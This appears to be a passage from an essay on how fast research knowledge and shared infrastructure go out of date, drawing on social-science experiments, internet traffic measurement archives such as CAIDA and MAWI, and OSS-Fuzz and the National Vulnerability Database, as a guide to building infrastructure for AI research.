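Social scientists who study the internet have debated the same problem. Munger argues that social science has progressed only because researchers accumulated knowledge faster than it decayed. In the simplest model, researchers add a fixed number of findings, a, each year, and a fraction d of the existing stock K goes out of date. The stock grows only while a is greater than dK, and levels off at a/d. A field that adds 100 findings a year levels off at 2,000 current findings if d is 0.05 and at 200 if d is 0.5. Munger thinks other errors matter more than decay for most questions in social science. But he doubts existing methods can cope with online behavior, where knowledge decays so quickly.

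His explanation starts with how researchers apply an old result to a new place. Suppose a training program raised the yearly earnings of people under 30 by $2,000 and of older people by $500. In a town where 70 percent of the trainees are under 30, the predicted average gain is 0.7 × $2,000 + 0.3 × $500, or $1,550. The prediction is reliable if the effect on each group is the same everywhere and if the original study included every group that lives in the new town. Statisticians call this second requirement the support condition.

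Reweighting the results of past studies often fails to predict the future, because the future contains conditions that no past study covered. Governments could once use censorship to secure favorable media coverage. This stopped working during the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010, because enough people had camera phones and internet access. Earlier studies of censorship included no societies where smartphones were widespread, so researchers could not have predicted the change by reweighting the results or by collecting a larger sample of the same societies.

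Munger does report one success. Economists used the sex of a family's first two children, which affects whether the parents have more, as a natural experiment in 166 combinations of country and year. With data from more than 50 of these, they could generally predict the effect in the others without bias. An archive that covers many different conditions can therefore help researchers predict results in new ones, as 39 years of weather data did for GraphCast. But if a country strictly enforced a two-child limit, the effect there would be zero, and researchers could not have predicted that from the archive.

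Munger's remedy is to do more descriptive research, which records what people do without trying to establish causes. Researchers usually need a new experiment to learn the effect of each new platform design, but an automated count of the platform's users takes almost no work to update. So k is close to 1 for the experiment and close to 0 for the count. Researchers also cannot go back and collect descriptive data later. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, began asking about social media before its importance for politics was obvious, and political scientists now want such data. Munger also praises the ANES, a long-running survey of American voters, whose strength is that its questions stay the same while the country changes. The survey is shared research infrastructure, and much of its value comes from studying a target that moves.

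### The reply, and the Meta experiments

In a later article Munger concluded that where decay is fast enough, rigorous causal knowledge is too expensive. Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*. They accept that an estimate may not hold in the future, but argue that it can still help researchers find a rough general rule that outlasts it. Their example is the germ theory of disease, which amounts to advice to look for a microorganism when people fall ill. This advice is extremely useful even though many diseases have other causes. Nobody can tell in advance which findings will lead to such rules, so they argue that researchers should not avoid a question merely because the answer will soon be out of date. Measuring a fast-changing effect may even be urgent, because nobody can measure it later.

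They also object to treating decay as unpredictable. Social findings often go out of date because people learn and adapt, and researchers can study how they do so. When American authorities published death rates from surgery, for instance, hospitals had a reason to prefer healthier patients, and the figures became a worse guide to the quality of care. Someone who looked at the hospitals' incentives could have predicted this.

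The reply shows that a finding can keep some of its value after its numbers go out of date, which is another case of parts that decay at different rates. It does not show that the remaining value justifies the cost of a large experiment. Jang and colleagues say they do not dismiss the question of resources, but they offer no way to settle it. *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization*, a preprint that derives limits on how uncertain an old estimate becomes, gives Munger's worry some empirical support. In its example, effects changed over time by more than the published margins of error. The preprint also concludes that researchers need both descriptive and causal knowledge to apply findings to the future.

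Munger returned to the question in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, which discusses the most ambitious experiments yet on social media. During the 2020 US election, Meta and 17 outside academics changed what large numbers of consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. In one experiment they replaced the algorithmic feed with posts in chronological order. Munger calls the experiments "simply beautiful". But in the summer of 2021 Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed to compete with TikTok, and the results came out only in 2023. He describes the study as "already historical" when it appeared. Nobody can repeat it on the 2020 version of the platform, and he sees no rigorous way to apply the results to the current one.

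Meta reportedly spent $20 to $25 million on the project, according to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website of Munger's later article, *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* (2024). In the article, Munger calls the studies the "pinnacle" of social science on social media and argues that governments should regulate the platforms without waiting for research to catch up.

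Munger's criticism is convincing about single experiments with a long delay before publication. The results remain good evidence about 2020, and they may still help with the kind of rough rule that Jang and colleagues have in mind, but three years was a long wait when the platform changed within one. The criticism is weaker as an argument against infrastructure. Munger points out that technology companies keep up with the internet by running thousands of experiments on millions of people, which they can do because they have built systems that make each further experiment easy to run. The academics in the Meta partnership had permission to use such a system once, and they could not simply repeat the experiment after the feed changed.

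### What premise 2 should say

Change in the target can even increase the value of some infrastructure. If an effect changes every year, researchers have to repeat the study every year, and a shared tool that makes the study cheaper saves money each time. The tool would save nothing if the effect never changed, because one good study would be enough. The benefit is much greater for instruments and testing software than for finished records, and it lasts only while the tool itself needs little adapting.

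Premise 2 should therefore read:

Research infrastructure repays its cost if it produces enough benefits before the target changes. It can also repay its cost over several changes if the benefits between one change and the next exceed the cost of adapting it, and those gains eventually add up to the cost of building it.

This version of the objection is strong against an expensive map of one AI model if the benefits are ten years away and nobody can update the map cheaply. Testing software is much less vulnerable to it if researchers can use the software within months and adapt it in a few weeks, even if developers replace their models every year.

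## Internet measurement

Network researchers have been building shared infrastructure for a fast-changing target since the 1990s, so their experience is a good test of premise 2.

Computers on the internet split the data they send into small packets. Machines called routers pass each packet from link to link until it reaches its destination. When packets arrive faster than a router can forward them, it holds some in a buffer. If the buffer fills up, the router drops the rest.

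### A target that would not hold still

Paxson and Floyd (1997), in *Why We Don't Know How to Simulate the Internet*, called the Internet "an immense moving target". It had grown from 9 million computers to 16 million during 1996. Even statistics that seemed reliable were unstable. The median file transfer at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory fell from 4,500 bytes in October 1992 to 2,100 bytes five months later. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because each figure came from at least 60,000 transfers and a few extreme values cannot move a median much. Floyd and Paxson (2001), in *Difficulties in Simulating the Internet*, reported further swings, with medians of 10,900 bytes in March 1998, 5,600 nine months later, and as much as 62,000 in 2000.

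People also kept finding new uses for the network. The laboratory had almost no Web traffic until late 1992, but that traffic then doubled every six weeks for two years. Floyd and Paxson later corrected the doubling time to seven or eight weeks, which still means that traffic grew by a factor of between 8,000 and 30,000. Forecasts from before 1993 were useless by 1994. The MBone, a system for broadcasting audio and video, did not exist in January 1992. Three years later it carried more than half of the data at one research laboratory, before the Web overtook it.

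Some research went out of date before anyone could use it. Most senders control their speed with a set of rules called TCP, and several groups designed routers to compensate for a weakness in Reno, one version of TCP. Floyd and Paxson pointed out that newer versions would have replaced Reno by the time anyone could install such routers. They contrasted their field with particle physics, where researchers can assume that the structure of reality will not change radically while they study it.

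### Why researchers cannot simply replay old traffic

One kind of infrastructure for this field is a library of packet traces, which are recordings of every packet that crossed a link, with its size and exact time. Paxson and Floyd explain why replaying a trace in a simulated network is a poor way to test a new design. Most senders slow down when they detect signs of congestion, such as lost packets. The timing of the packets in a trace therefore depends on how busy the network was when the trace was recorded, including parts of the network that the trace does not cover.

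Suppose a sender slowed down to one megabit a second because of congestion somewhere beyond the recorded link. If a researcher replays the trace in a simulated network, the packets still arrive at one megabit a second, although the real sender would have sped up without that congestion and slowed down further with more of it. The results look plausible, so the researcher gets no warning of the error.

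Paxson and Floyd advised researchers to use traces to work out what the sources of traffic were trying to do. For example, a user requests a page, the server answers with 40 kilobytes, and the user reads for ten seconds before requesting another. The state of the network has little effect on most of this, so a simulated sender can start from the same requests and adjust its speed to the new conditions. People do sometimes give up on a slow connection, and some video services send less detail when the network is busy. But a description of the sources generally carries over to a changed network much better than packet timings from the same trace, so it stays useful for longer.

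Floyd and Paxson also recommended running each simulation under a wide range of conditions, often varying them by factors of ten, since a result from a single set of conditions is weak evidence of how next year's network will behave. Floyd helped to develop a shared simulator called NS. Many researchers contributed protocols to it, which divided the work of maintaining it, though she and Paxson warned that the same bugs might mislead everyone who used it.

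### The search for invariants

Paxson and Floyd wrote that when everything seems to be changing, any invariant is "a rare piece of bedrock" to build on. They counted a regularity as an invariant only if measurements had confirmed it in a very wide range of environments. They did not trust proposed invariants that rested on theory alone, because measurements had so often proved the theory wrong.

Some of the invariants on their lists come from human habits. Network activity rises at about eight or nine in the morning, dips at lunch, falls after office hours and picks up again in the evening, and it is lower at weekends. People start sessions, such as remote logins, at random and independently of each other, at an average rate that changes from hour to hour. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The gaps between a person's keystrokes also follow a consistent pattern. Another invariant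 comes from geography. A signal needs at least 20 milliseconds to get from New York to Paris, so a round trip takes at least 40, however good the equipment.

Two invariants describe sizes. The sizes of most connections roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. The largest connections are more common than this curve predicts and form a heavy tail, where the chance that a transfer is larger than x is proportional to x^(−α), with α less than 2. If α is 1.2, transfers above 10 gigabytes are only about 16 times rarer than transfers above 1 gigabyte.

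One surprising invariant is that traffic is self-similar, which means that a graph of it looks much the same whether each point covers a second or a minute. Real traffic stays bursty even when averaged over a few minutes, whereas traffic made of independently arriving packets would look smooth because its busy and quiet moments would cancel out. Researchers measure this with a number called H. When they average the traffic over periods of m seconds, the typical fluctuation shrinks in proportion to m^(H−1). Averaging over 100 seconds instead of one makes the fluctuations ten times smaller for independent packets, which have an H of 0.5, but only about 1.6 times smaller if H is 0.9. This can matter to engineers because a buffer large enough for short bursts may overflow during long ones.

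### How the invariants fared

Some network researchers doubted that anything so regular could last. According to a common saying, the internet is "a living beast", and results about it may be out of date before publication. Borgnat and colleagues tested this in *Seven Years and One Day*, using the MAWI archive, a public collection of 15-minute traces that a Japanese research network has recorded daily since 2001. Fontugne, Abry and colleagues (2017) extended the test to 14 years, with 1,176 traces, in *Scaling in Internet Traffic*.

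The traffic remained self-similar. At time scales above about a second, its Hurst parameter, H, was typically around 0.86 until 2006, when the network's operators moved to a link with ten times the capacity, and around 0.94 afterwards. H did not drift towards 0.5, although some researchers had predicted it would as more people shared faster links.

Fontugne and colleagues also tested an explanation for the self-similarity. Mathematicians had proved in the 1990s that heavy-tailed transfer sizes would produce self-similar traffic, because a few enormous transfers keep a link busy for a long time. The theory predicts that H = (3 − α)/2. In a three-day trace from 2013, α was 1.19, so the predicted H was 0.905, and the measured H was 0.9. The same trace confirmed the daily cycle, with about twice as many packets a second in working hours as at night. The heavy-tail explanation gives some reason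 to expect the invariant to last, since it depends on the mix of small and enormous transfers, not on any particular technology.

The researchers could see this stability only because they had better statistical methods than their predecessors. Almost every day's trace contained an anomaly, such as an attack or a computer worm. The Sasser worm accounted for 68 percent of packets at its peak. Other researchers also caused a large disturbance by probing 3.4 million blocks of addresses every 11 minutes to detect outages. To limit such effects, Fontugne and colleagues divided each trace into 16 parts by the sender's address, analyzed each part separately and took the median. An attack from one address affects only one part, so it barely changes the median. Without this step, the estimates of H varied so much from day to day that the researchers would have wrongly concluded there was no invariant.

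The evidence is less clear for time scales below a second. In *A Nonstationary Poisson View of Internet Traffic*, Karagiannis, Molle and colleagues studied traffic from 2002 and 2003 on a large American backbone link (a fast link between regions). They found that packets arrived almost independently of each other at these short scales, probably because the irregularities of so many senders canceled out. But Fontugne and colleagues found short bursts throughout the 14 years they studied, and *A Longitudinal Study of Small-Time Scaling Behavior of Internet Traffic* found stronger short-term correlations in recent traces than in older ones. Paxson and Floyd had claimed self-similarity only for periods from hundreds of milliseconds to tens of minutes, and Karagiannis and colleagues also found long-range correlations at a second and above.

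Karagiannis, Molle and Faloutsos point out in *Long-Range Dependence* that H is still difficult to measure reliably. Real changes in traffic can look like persistence, the reverse of the hydrologists' problem. The 14-year test also covers only one network, but *A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009) notes that many other studies have replicated the original finding.

The other invariants had a more mixed record even when Floyd and Paxson published their second list. Two research groups had confirmed the random arrival of sessions by 1998, and Paxson and Floyd had confirmed another group's finding about keystrokes. But the log-normal rule for connection sizes had already fit poorly in some cases, because connections varied so much between sites and over time. An invariant can also stay true but stop being useful, since the timing of keystrokes in remote logins does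 little to describe a link that mostly carries Web traffic, as the Japanese one did.

The MAWI archive was shared infrastructure, and much of its value, like that of the ANES survey of American voters, came from changes in what it measured.

### The traces that went stale

The most widely used American traces come from CAIDA, a research center at the University of California San Diego. It records traffic on commercial backbone links, removes the contents, disguises the addresses and shares the result with approved researchers. Few others can do this, because network companies worry about their customers' privacy.

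CAIDA lost its last monitor in January 2019 after a series of upgrades to faster links, and did not install a replacement until October 2023. In *ILANDS*, an overview of the project, Claffy, Huffaker and colleagues report that requests for traces fell as the old traces became stale and jumped in 2024 after new monitors were running. We would expect this pattern if the objection were right.

But researchers kept using the old traces for much longer than the objection suggests. Claffy and colleagues count 350 publications that used them between October 2021 and February 2025, when even the newest trace was between almost three and six years old. Some of these projects had probably begun when the traces were newer. In 2024, however, CAIDA approved 112 new or continuing users for the 2019 traces and only 18 for the 2024 ones. This may be partly because the new traces became available only during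 that year and a single hour takes up about two terabytes.

The age of a trace also matters more for some purposes than for others. Researchers use the traces to test, for example, methods for storing popular content or processing packets at high speed. These tests need realistic packet streams, but not always recent ones. A trace from 2019 is much weaker evidence about what people do online today. For several years researchers could not get newer traces from CAIDA, so their continued use of the old ones does not prove that those were good enough.

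The replacement monitor soon ran into the same problem. It could record a link carrying 100 gigabits a second, but in December 2024, when CAIDA had been sharing monthly traces for only eight months, the operator upgraded the link to 400. According to CAIDA (2026), the center moved to another 100-gigabit link, between Los Angeles and Dallas, and now publishes the traces from before and after the move as separate datasets. Anyone who compares them has to work out whether a difference comes from a change in the internet or from the change of link.

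### An archive of old routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which use a protocol called BGP to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. A network can also announce addresses that belong to someone else, by mistake or on purpose, and so divert traffic meant for those addresses. RouteViews, a project at the University of Oregon, has recorded these announcements for 28 years.

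This archive has kept its value better than CAIDA's traces. A researcher who investigates an old diversion still needs the announcements from that day. RouteViews also did not have to replace its equipment whenever a link became faster, because it collects announcements, not traffic. Claffy and colleagues count 320 publications that used BGP data between October 2021 and February 2025, almost as many as for the traces. They add that about 20,000 people a year download CAIDA datasets based on BGP, and that NIST, an American standards agency, relies on RouteViews for its research on routing security.

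Still, the archive needs constant work. RouteViews and similar projects receive data directly from only about 1 percent of active networks, according to CAIDA. The projects keep adding networks, but the internet has grown too, so that share has not risen in two decades. Much of the work has therefore gone into preventing their coverage from shrinking.

### What the use figures are worth

In 2025, CAIDA's service for ranking networks received requests from nearly two million internet addresses. More than 1.2 million of these came from one burst of automated scanning in late December, and only 8,507 addresses made more than 100 requests during the year. CAIDA's most popular public dataset, which shows which network each block of addresses belongs to, had 56,717 downloaders in 2025, compared with about 7,300 downloads in the first ten months of 2024. CAIDA tried to filter out bots, but it had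 no data administrator for almost a year and says its tracking suffered.

Publication counts are harder to inflate by accident. CAIDA knows of 162 papers by outside researchers that used its data in 2025, down from 304 in 2024. Of the 162, 68 used the backbone traces. It is unclear how much of the drop is real, because many researchers forget to report their papers and CAIDA has to search for them. CAIDA has started a project to find out whether AI can distinguish papers that use a dataset from those that only mention it, and found the task "far harder than it sounded".

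In 2024 CAIDA spent about $2.4 million on infrastructure and data sharing, or roughly $7,900 for each outside paper. In 2025 it spent $1.9 million, or roughly $11,900 for each. If papers were the only benefit, the data had to save the average project at least that much to justify the spending. This seems plausible for the traces, since a single research group could hardly monitor a commercial backbone link for $12,000. But these figures exclude spending by partners such as the University of Oregon. Some authors could also have used other data at little cost, and some papers may have had no practical value for anyone. The figures show continued demand for the infrastructure, but they don't establish that its benefits exceeded its cost.

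Some of CAIDA's projects had too few users. CAIDA spent several years developing FANTAIL, a service for searching records of the paths that packets take, but stopped supporting it in 2025 because it had few users and too little funding. Most of the American researchers CAIDA surveyed about another tool, BGPStream, had switched to a newer, better-maintained alternative.

Funding has been unreliable even for the popular parts. CAIDA's *Global Measurement Infrastructure (GMI) Design Project Monitor Specification Report v1.0.1* states that researchers usually cannot keep measurements going beyond a grant of two or three years, let alone for decades. The US National Science Foundation funded a three-and-a-half-year design project, which CAIDA finished in 2025. CAIDA then asked for money to build only part of the design, mainly a platform of small computers around the world that send test packets.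 In June 2026 it was still waiting for a decision. Its total spending fell from $6.2 million in 2024 to $4.3 million in 2025.

Funders of AI infrastructure should take this as a warning about upkeep. The gap in the traces from 2019 to 2023 began with a technical change, but CAIDA eventually showed that a replacement monitor was possible. An asset can go out of date because nobody has the money or access to renew it, even when people still want it.

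### When a core protocol changes

CAIDA's network telescope records packets sent to unused addresses. It covers about 12 million of the 4.3 billion possible addresses in IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems. Nobody has a good reason to send anything to these addresses, so most of what arrives comes from faulty equipment, attackers looking for vulnerable computers, or the victims of certain attacks.

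The victims appear in the data because some attackers flood them with packets that carry random false return addresses. A victim replies to those addresses, and about one reply in 360 goes to the telescope. If a victim sends 100,000 replies, the telescope receives about 280 of them, so researchers can identify the victim without monitoring its network. Researchers have used the data in more than 300 publications, on subjects from computer worms to government censorship.

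Männel, Mücke and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Operating a Large Network Telescope*, describe two decades of running the telescope as "challenging but often taken for granted". Parts of its address range are in use, and the owner keeps leasing out more, so the operators have to keep updating the filter that removes legitimate traffic. An error in the filter could make ordinary traffic look like an attack. The researchers developed a way to find such faults using outsiders' routine scans of the internet. If a scan that should have reached every address in the telescope is missing from some, something is probably wrong.

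Network telescopes are losing their unused addresses, which are now worth a lot of money. CAIDA's telescope lost 37 percent of its addresses within a decade, and a similar one run by Merit, a network operator in Michigan, lost 97 percent. Many attackers also now use large numbers of hijacked computers and have less need for false return addresses, so these telescopes miss their attacks.

So far the operators have been able to adapt because IPv4 has stayed much the same. This stability is a large advantage over AI research, and it helped the other projects as well. A 100-gigabit link carries the same basic kinds of packet as a 10-gigabit one, so much of the software for analyzing traces still works after an upgrade. BGP has also kept its basic form for decades.

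The newer addressing system, IPv6, lacks that advantage. It has 2¹²⁸ possible addresses, about 8 × 10²⁸ times as many as IPv4. Attackers cannot search so many at random, so a telescope that only waits for packets receives very few. CAIDA and its partners could draw on their experience with IPv4, but they needed a new design. They attracted scanners to a new telescope by announcing its addresses, adding them to lists of likely targets and setting up decoy computers, and recorded more than 600 million packets in ten months.

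A new AI model could resemble a faster link, which requires new equipment but leaves most methods intact, or a new addressing system. Which one it resembles depends on what regularities AI models share, and developers have no common protocol that forces them to keep any.

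## Software security

Developers of popular programs change the code daily, and any change can introduce a security flaw. Shared infrastructure for testing software therefore has a target that changes at least as fast as the internet. Much of the infrastructure's value comes from these changes, because code that never changed would need thorough testing only once.

### How fuzzing works

Fuzzing tests a program automatically with huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes and security flaws. In the early 1990s, Miller and colleagues gave random strings of characters to 88 programs, and more than 24 percent crashed, as Kato, Shirai and colleagues recount in *Raise or Check?* (2026).

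Modern fuzzers are less random. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe the usual method, which starts from a pool of sample inputs and repeats four steps:

1. Pick an input from the pool and change it slightly, for example by flipping one bit.
2. Run the program on the changed input and record which parts of the code it executes.
3. If the program fails, report the failure and save the input that caused it.
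4. If the program does not fail but executes code that no earlier input reached, add the new input to the pool.

Every PNG image file, for example, begins with the same eight bytes. A random file has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of starting with them, so a program that reads PNG images would reject nearly all random files immediately. A fuzzer that starts with a real image and keeps every variant that reaches new code can get much further into the program's code.

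To fuzz a program, someone has to write a harness, a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's generated inputs to the program in a form it accepts. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) gives the example of libpng, a PNG image library whose harness loads and processes image files that the fuzzer has made. Whatever the program, the fuzzer gives the harness a string of bytes and its length, and the harness then calls a few of the program's own functions. Developers can rewrite how libpng decompresses an image without changing the harness, as long as those functions still accept the same inputs.

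Some of the worst bugs do not crash a program. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read private data from a server's memory while the server kept running normally. Fuzzers therefore usually run a version of the program with extra checks called sanitizers. These crash the program as soon as it reads memory it should not, which lets the fuzzer detect the error.

### OSS-Fuzz

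Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 as a free service for fuzzing important open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By August 2025 it covered 1,320 projects, according to Kato and colleagues. Each project's developers or outside contributors write the harnesses and build instructions. By default, OSS-Fuzz fetches the latest code, rebuilds the program and fuzzes it once a day.

When the program crashes, OSS-Fuzz checks that the bug is new and shortens the input that caused it. It then looks for the change that introduced the bug by repeatedly testing the version halfway between the last one known to work and the first one known to crash, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 changes. OSS-Fuzz sends the developers a private report and keeps rerunning the input until the program no longer fails. Most of this work is automated, but a person has to write the fix.

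By May 2025 the service had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could exploit) and 50,000 other bugs, as Görz, Schilling and colleagues report in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2026).

### Why testing pays on changing code

*Regression Greybox Fuzzing* (Zhu and Böhme, 2021) examined about 23,000 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had reported and found that 77 percent were regressions, meaning bugs introduced by recent code changes. A newly enrolled project usually produced two or three reports a day at first, as the fuzzer worked through bugs that had built up over the years. The rate then settled at three or four a week. The share of regressions rose from 20 percent for a project's first bug to 92 percent after a few hundred bugs.

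If 8 percent of 3.5 weekly reports concern older bugs, a mature project with frozen code would get roughly one report every three or four weeks, and that rate would probably fall as the old bugs ran out. So more than nine-tenths of the later reports exist because developers keep changing the code. Users would be better off if developers made no new mistakes, but since they do, a harness written years ago keeps finding new bugs.

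Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, found the same pattern in 1.12 million fuzzing sessions on 878 projects. OSS-Fuzz found a bug in 36 percent of projects in their first session and in 20 percent in their second. The figure fell below 5 percent by the 26th session and stayed near 2.19 percent for more than 2,000 sessions. At one session a day, about eight sessions a year would find a bug in an average project. This is far below Zhu and Böhme's rate, partly because Shirai and colleagues left out bugs that developers had not fixed and counted a session once however many bugs it found.

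Continuous testing does not always find a new bug quickly. Ding and Le Goues used OSS-Fuzz's own records of when a program began to fail, and found a median of five days between a bug's appearance and its detection. Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, traced bugs back to the code change that probably caused them, and found a median of 324 days. They could do this for only about 8,000 of the 44,102 reports they collected, and some of those bugs probably predated the project's enrollment in OSS-Fuzz. Developers took a median of only two days to fix a bug once OSS-Fuzz had detected it, so most of the delay was in finding the bug.

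### How long a harness keeps working

A harness could go out of date as the program around it changes. Görz and colleagues tested how often this happens, using OSS-Fuzz data from October 2016 to October 2024. From 510 C and C++ projects, they kept the 342 that had at least one coverage measurement, one bug, one harness update and 5,000 changed lines of code. Coverage is the share of a program's lines that the fuzzer executes.

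The researchers split each project's history at every update to its harnesses, treating updates within three days of each other as one, which gave them 9,609 harness versions. They took the highest coverage in a version's first three days as its starting point and followed the coverage until the next update. They did the same for the number of bugs found per changed line of code, since a project that changes more has more new bugs to find. They repeated both analyses with the number of changed lines in place of time, because time can pass without anyone editing the code.

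Average and median coverage hardly changed. Coverage showed a small but statistically significant decline over the first 36 weeks. When measured by code changes instead of time, it declined slightly, and only after about 75,000 changed lines. The rate of finding bugs also held steady after an initial burst. Some harnesses improved without an update, because developers fixed a bug that had been blocking the fuzzer or added code that the old harness could already reach.

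Some losses were much larger than the averages. About 5 percent of fuzz targets, the individual entry points that make up a harness, lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update, and the share grew with time. Five percent in six months corresponds to a yearly rate of −ln(0.95)/0.5, or about 0.10. Even if each of these losses had destroyed the target's value completely, the formula for sudden breaks would give a present value of about seven years of full benefit, assuming a discount rate of 3 percent and a payoff lag of six months, compared with 1.45 years for an asset that decays at 0.5 a year.

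Updates were still useful. Görz and colleagues compared the weeks before and after an update for 6,411 harness versions. Coverage barely changed, but the fuzzer found significantly more bugs per changed line, and projects that updated their harnesses more often also found bugs at higher rates. Developers may also update the harnesses that most need it. If so, the versions that went a long time without an update were unusually durable, and the average harness would do worse than those versions did if all maintenance stopped.

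### Harnesses that fail without anyone noticing

Görz and colleagues also left out harnesses that had stopped working. Counting them as zero coverage would have dominated the results, and a complete failure is easy to detect. Such failures are common. In the 342 projects, 18 percent of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because the software had failed to build. The researchers cite an earlier study by Nourry and colleagues, in which only 5 percent of builds failed for the median project and developers fixed 80 percent of the failures within a day. The durability that Görz and colleagues found therefore applies only to harnesses that still build, which requires ongoing maintenance.

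Partial failures can last much longer. Curl, a widely used file-transfer program, was poorly fuzzed for about a year from the end of 2022. Some of its fuzz targets depended on OpenSSL, which had stopped building. The other targets still worked, so OSS-Fuzz did not report a failed build. Curl's developers realized only during a security review in 2024 that they had "accidentally drastically shrunk the fuzzing coverage".

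To find out why coverage falls, Görz and colleagues studied 322 cases by hand, most of them lasting drops of at least 5 percent.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The pool of saved inputs collapsed or stayed tiny, usually with errors in the coverage measurement | 158 |
| Developers added or changed code in the project | 71 |
| The coverage report began to include code from outside the project | 47 |
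| Some fuzz targets no longer built | 27 |
| Other or unclear | 19 |

Only 71 of the cases came from changes to the project's own code, and 23 of those were harmless, because only the count of reachable lines had changed. In one of the real cases, a program for industrial communication began stopping early when it received a certain type of message. Many of the fuzzer's saved inputs contained such a message, so they no longer reached later code. In another, developers accidentally lost coverage when they simplified a harness.

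The largest group has more to do with the monitoring than with the programs. When a coverage measurement ran out of memory or time, OSS-Fuzz ignored the error and published the partial result as if it were complete. For sudo, a program that controls administrator access on many computers, the recorded pool of inputs fell from about 12,000 to 21. Görz and colleagues worked with Google to report these errors. They also added warnings for fuzz targets that disappear and for coverage that drops more than 5 percent below its 30-day high. At the end of July 2025, 105 of 1,957 fuzz targets had a warning. Developers still have to visit a web page to see the warnings.

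### Steady coverage can be steadily poor

A harness can reach little of a program for years without its coverage declining. Of those 1,957 fuzz targets, 85 percent reached less than 30 percent of the code that an automatic analysis classified as reachable.

In December 2024 a researcher at GitHub, the code-hosting company, found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux computers. OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains that GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which covered around 19 percent of its code, while OpenSSL had 139. The researcher blames a "false sense of confidence" among developers who enroll a project and then forget about it.

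Better coverage would not have exposed every bug. Poppler, which displays PDF files, had 16 fuzzers and about 60 percent coverage. But a document viewer built on Poppler also relied on a library for an old scanning format, and OSS-Fuzz did not test that library. The GitHub researcher found a critical flaw there that let an attacker take over a computer when its user opened a malicious file. Other bugs appear only with an input of more than two gigabytes or after hours of running time, but fuzzers usually allow each test well under a second.

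Much of this is a shortage of people to write harnesses, which AI has begun to reduce. By late 2024, Google had used language models to write fuzzing harnesses that reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. These harnesses exposed 26 new vulnerabilities in software that OSS-Fuzz had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was a flaw in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades, and Google believes the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. The models also did much of the related work, such as fixing harnesses that failed to compile and sorting the crashes found during fuzzing.

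In July 2026 Google extended the automation to repairs. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how OSS-Fuzz now passes some crashes to an AI system called CodeMender, which looks for the cause and writes a fix. The service tests each fix before sending it to the developers, and for now Google's engineers also review it. AI is thus reducing the work of maintaining harnesses that already needed little maintenance.

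AI may also replace some fuzzing. Language models can now find vulnerabilities by reading the code, including kinds that never cause a crash. Kilian and Ingram, who work for Google, reply that such scanners raise many false alarms and that running the best models continuously on large projects costs too much for most developers. The cost objection has been weaker since October 2026, when Anthropic began offering free periodic scans to important open-source projects. If fuzzing does become obsolete, it will be far more because a better method arrived than because the software changed.

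### A catalogue that fell behind

The US National Vulnerability Database serves the same field but has fared much worse. When someone discloses a vulnerability, it usually receives an identifier called a CVE number. The standards agency NIST runs the database, which automatically copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Analysts then add details such as a severity score and the affected versions of each product, as Poireault explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (2026). Security teams use these details to decide what to fix first.

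Submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). NIST's analysts completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but did not clear a backlog that had been growing since early 2024. On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyze every entry. It now gives priority to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited and those in critical software or software that the federal government uses. It still lists the others, but without a date for analysis. NIST also moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled" and stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter had supplied one.

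NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that day, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). At the time, an engineer at Cisco expected 70,135 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. The count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026). Even if the analysts matched their record year, they could cover at most 42 percent of that total.

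The US government has since looked for ways to repair the system, but none of its steps has restored the analysis of every entry. In May the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published its *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) and gave NIST 60 days to produce a plan for acting on the recommendations. In August NIST asked the public 30 questions about modernizing the database with automation and AI, with answers due by October 13. NIST's page about the request (NIST, 2026) also announced a webinar on early results from a new tool already in use at the database. In September CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, proposed a framework for improving the quality of the records themselves, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*.

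The database fell behind because each new entry takes an analyst's time, not because the old entries went out of date. A correct description of a flaw in a 2019 program is still correct, and still useful to anyone who runs that program. But if each entry takes the same time, the work more than doubles when the number of new entries a year does. *VDB Woes* (2026), the first post in a blog series on such databases from Rants of Deranged Squirrel, likewise lists the two biggest hurdles as the time needed for analysis, "which translates to team size", and the fact that the job never ends.

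Someone writes a fuzzing harness once and repairs it occasionally, and testing another day's changes takes only computer time. People have to act when the program crashes, but they already have an input that reproduces the problem. Kilian and Ingram put OSS-Fuzz's false alarm rate near zero.

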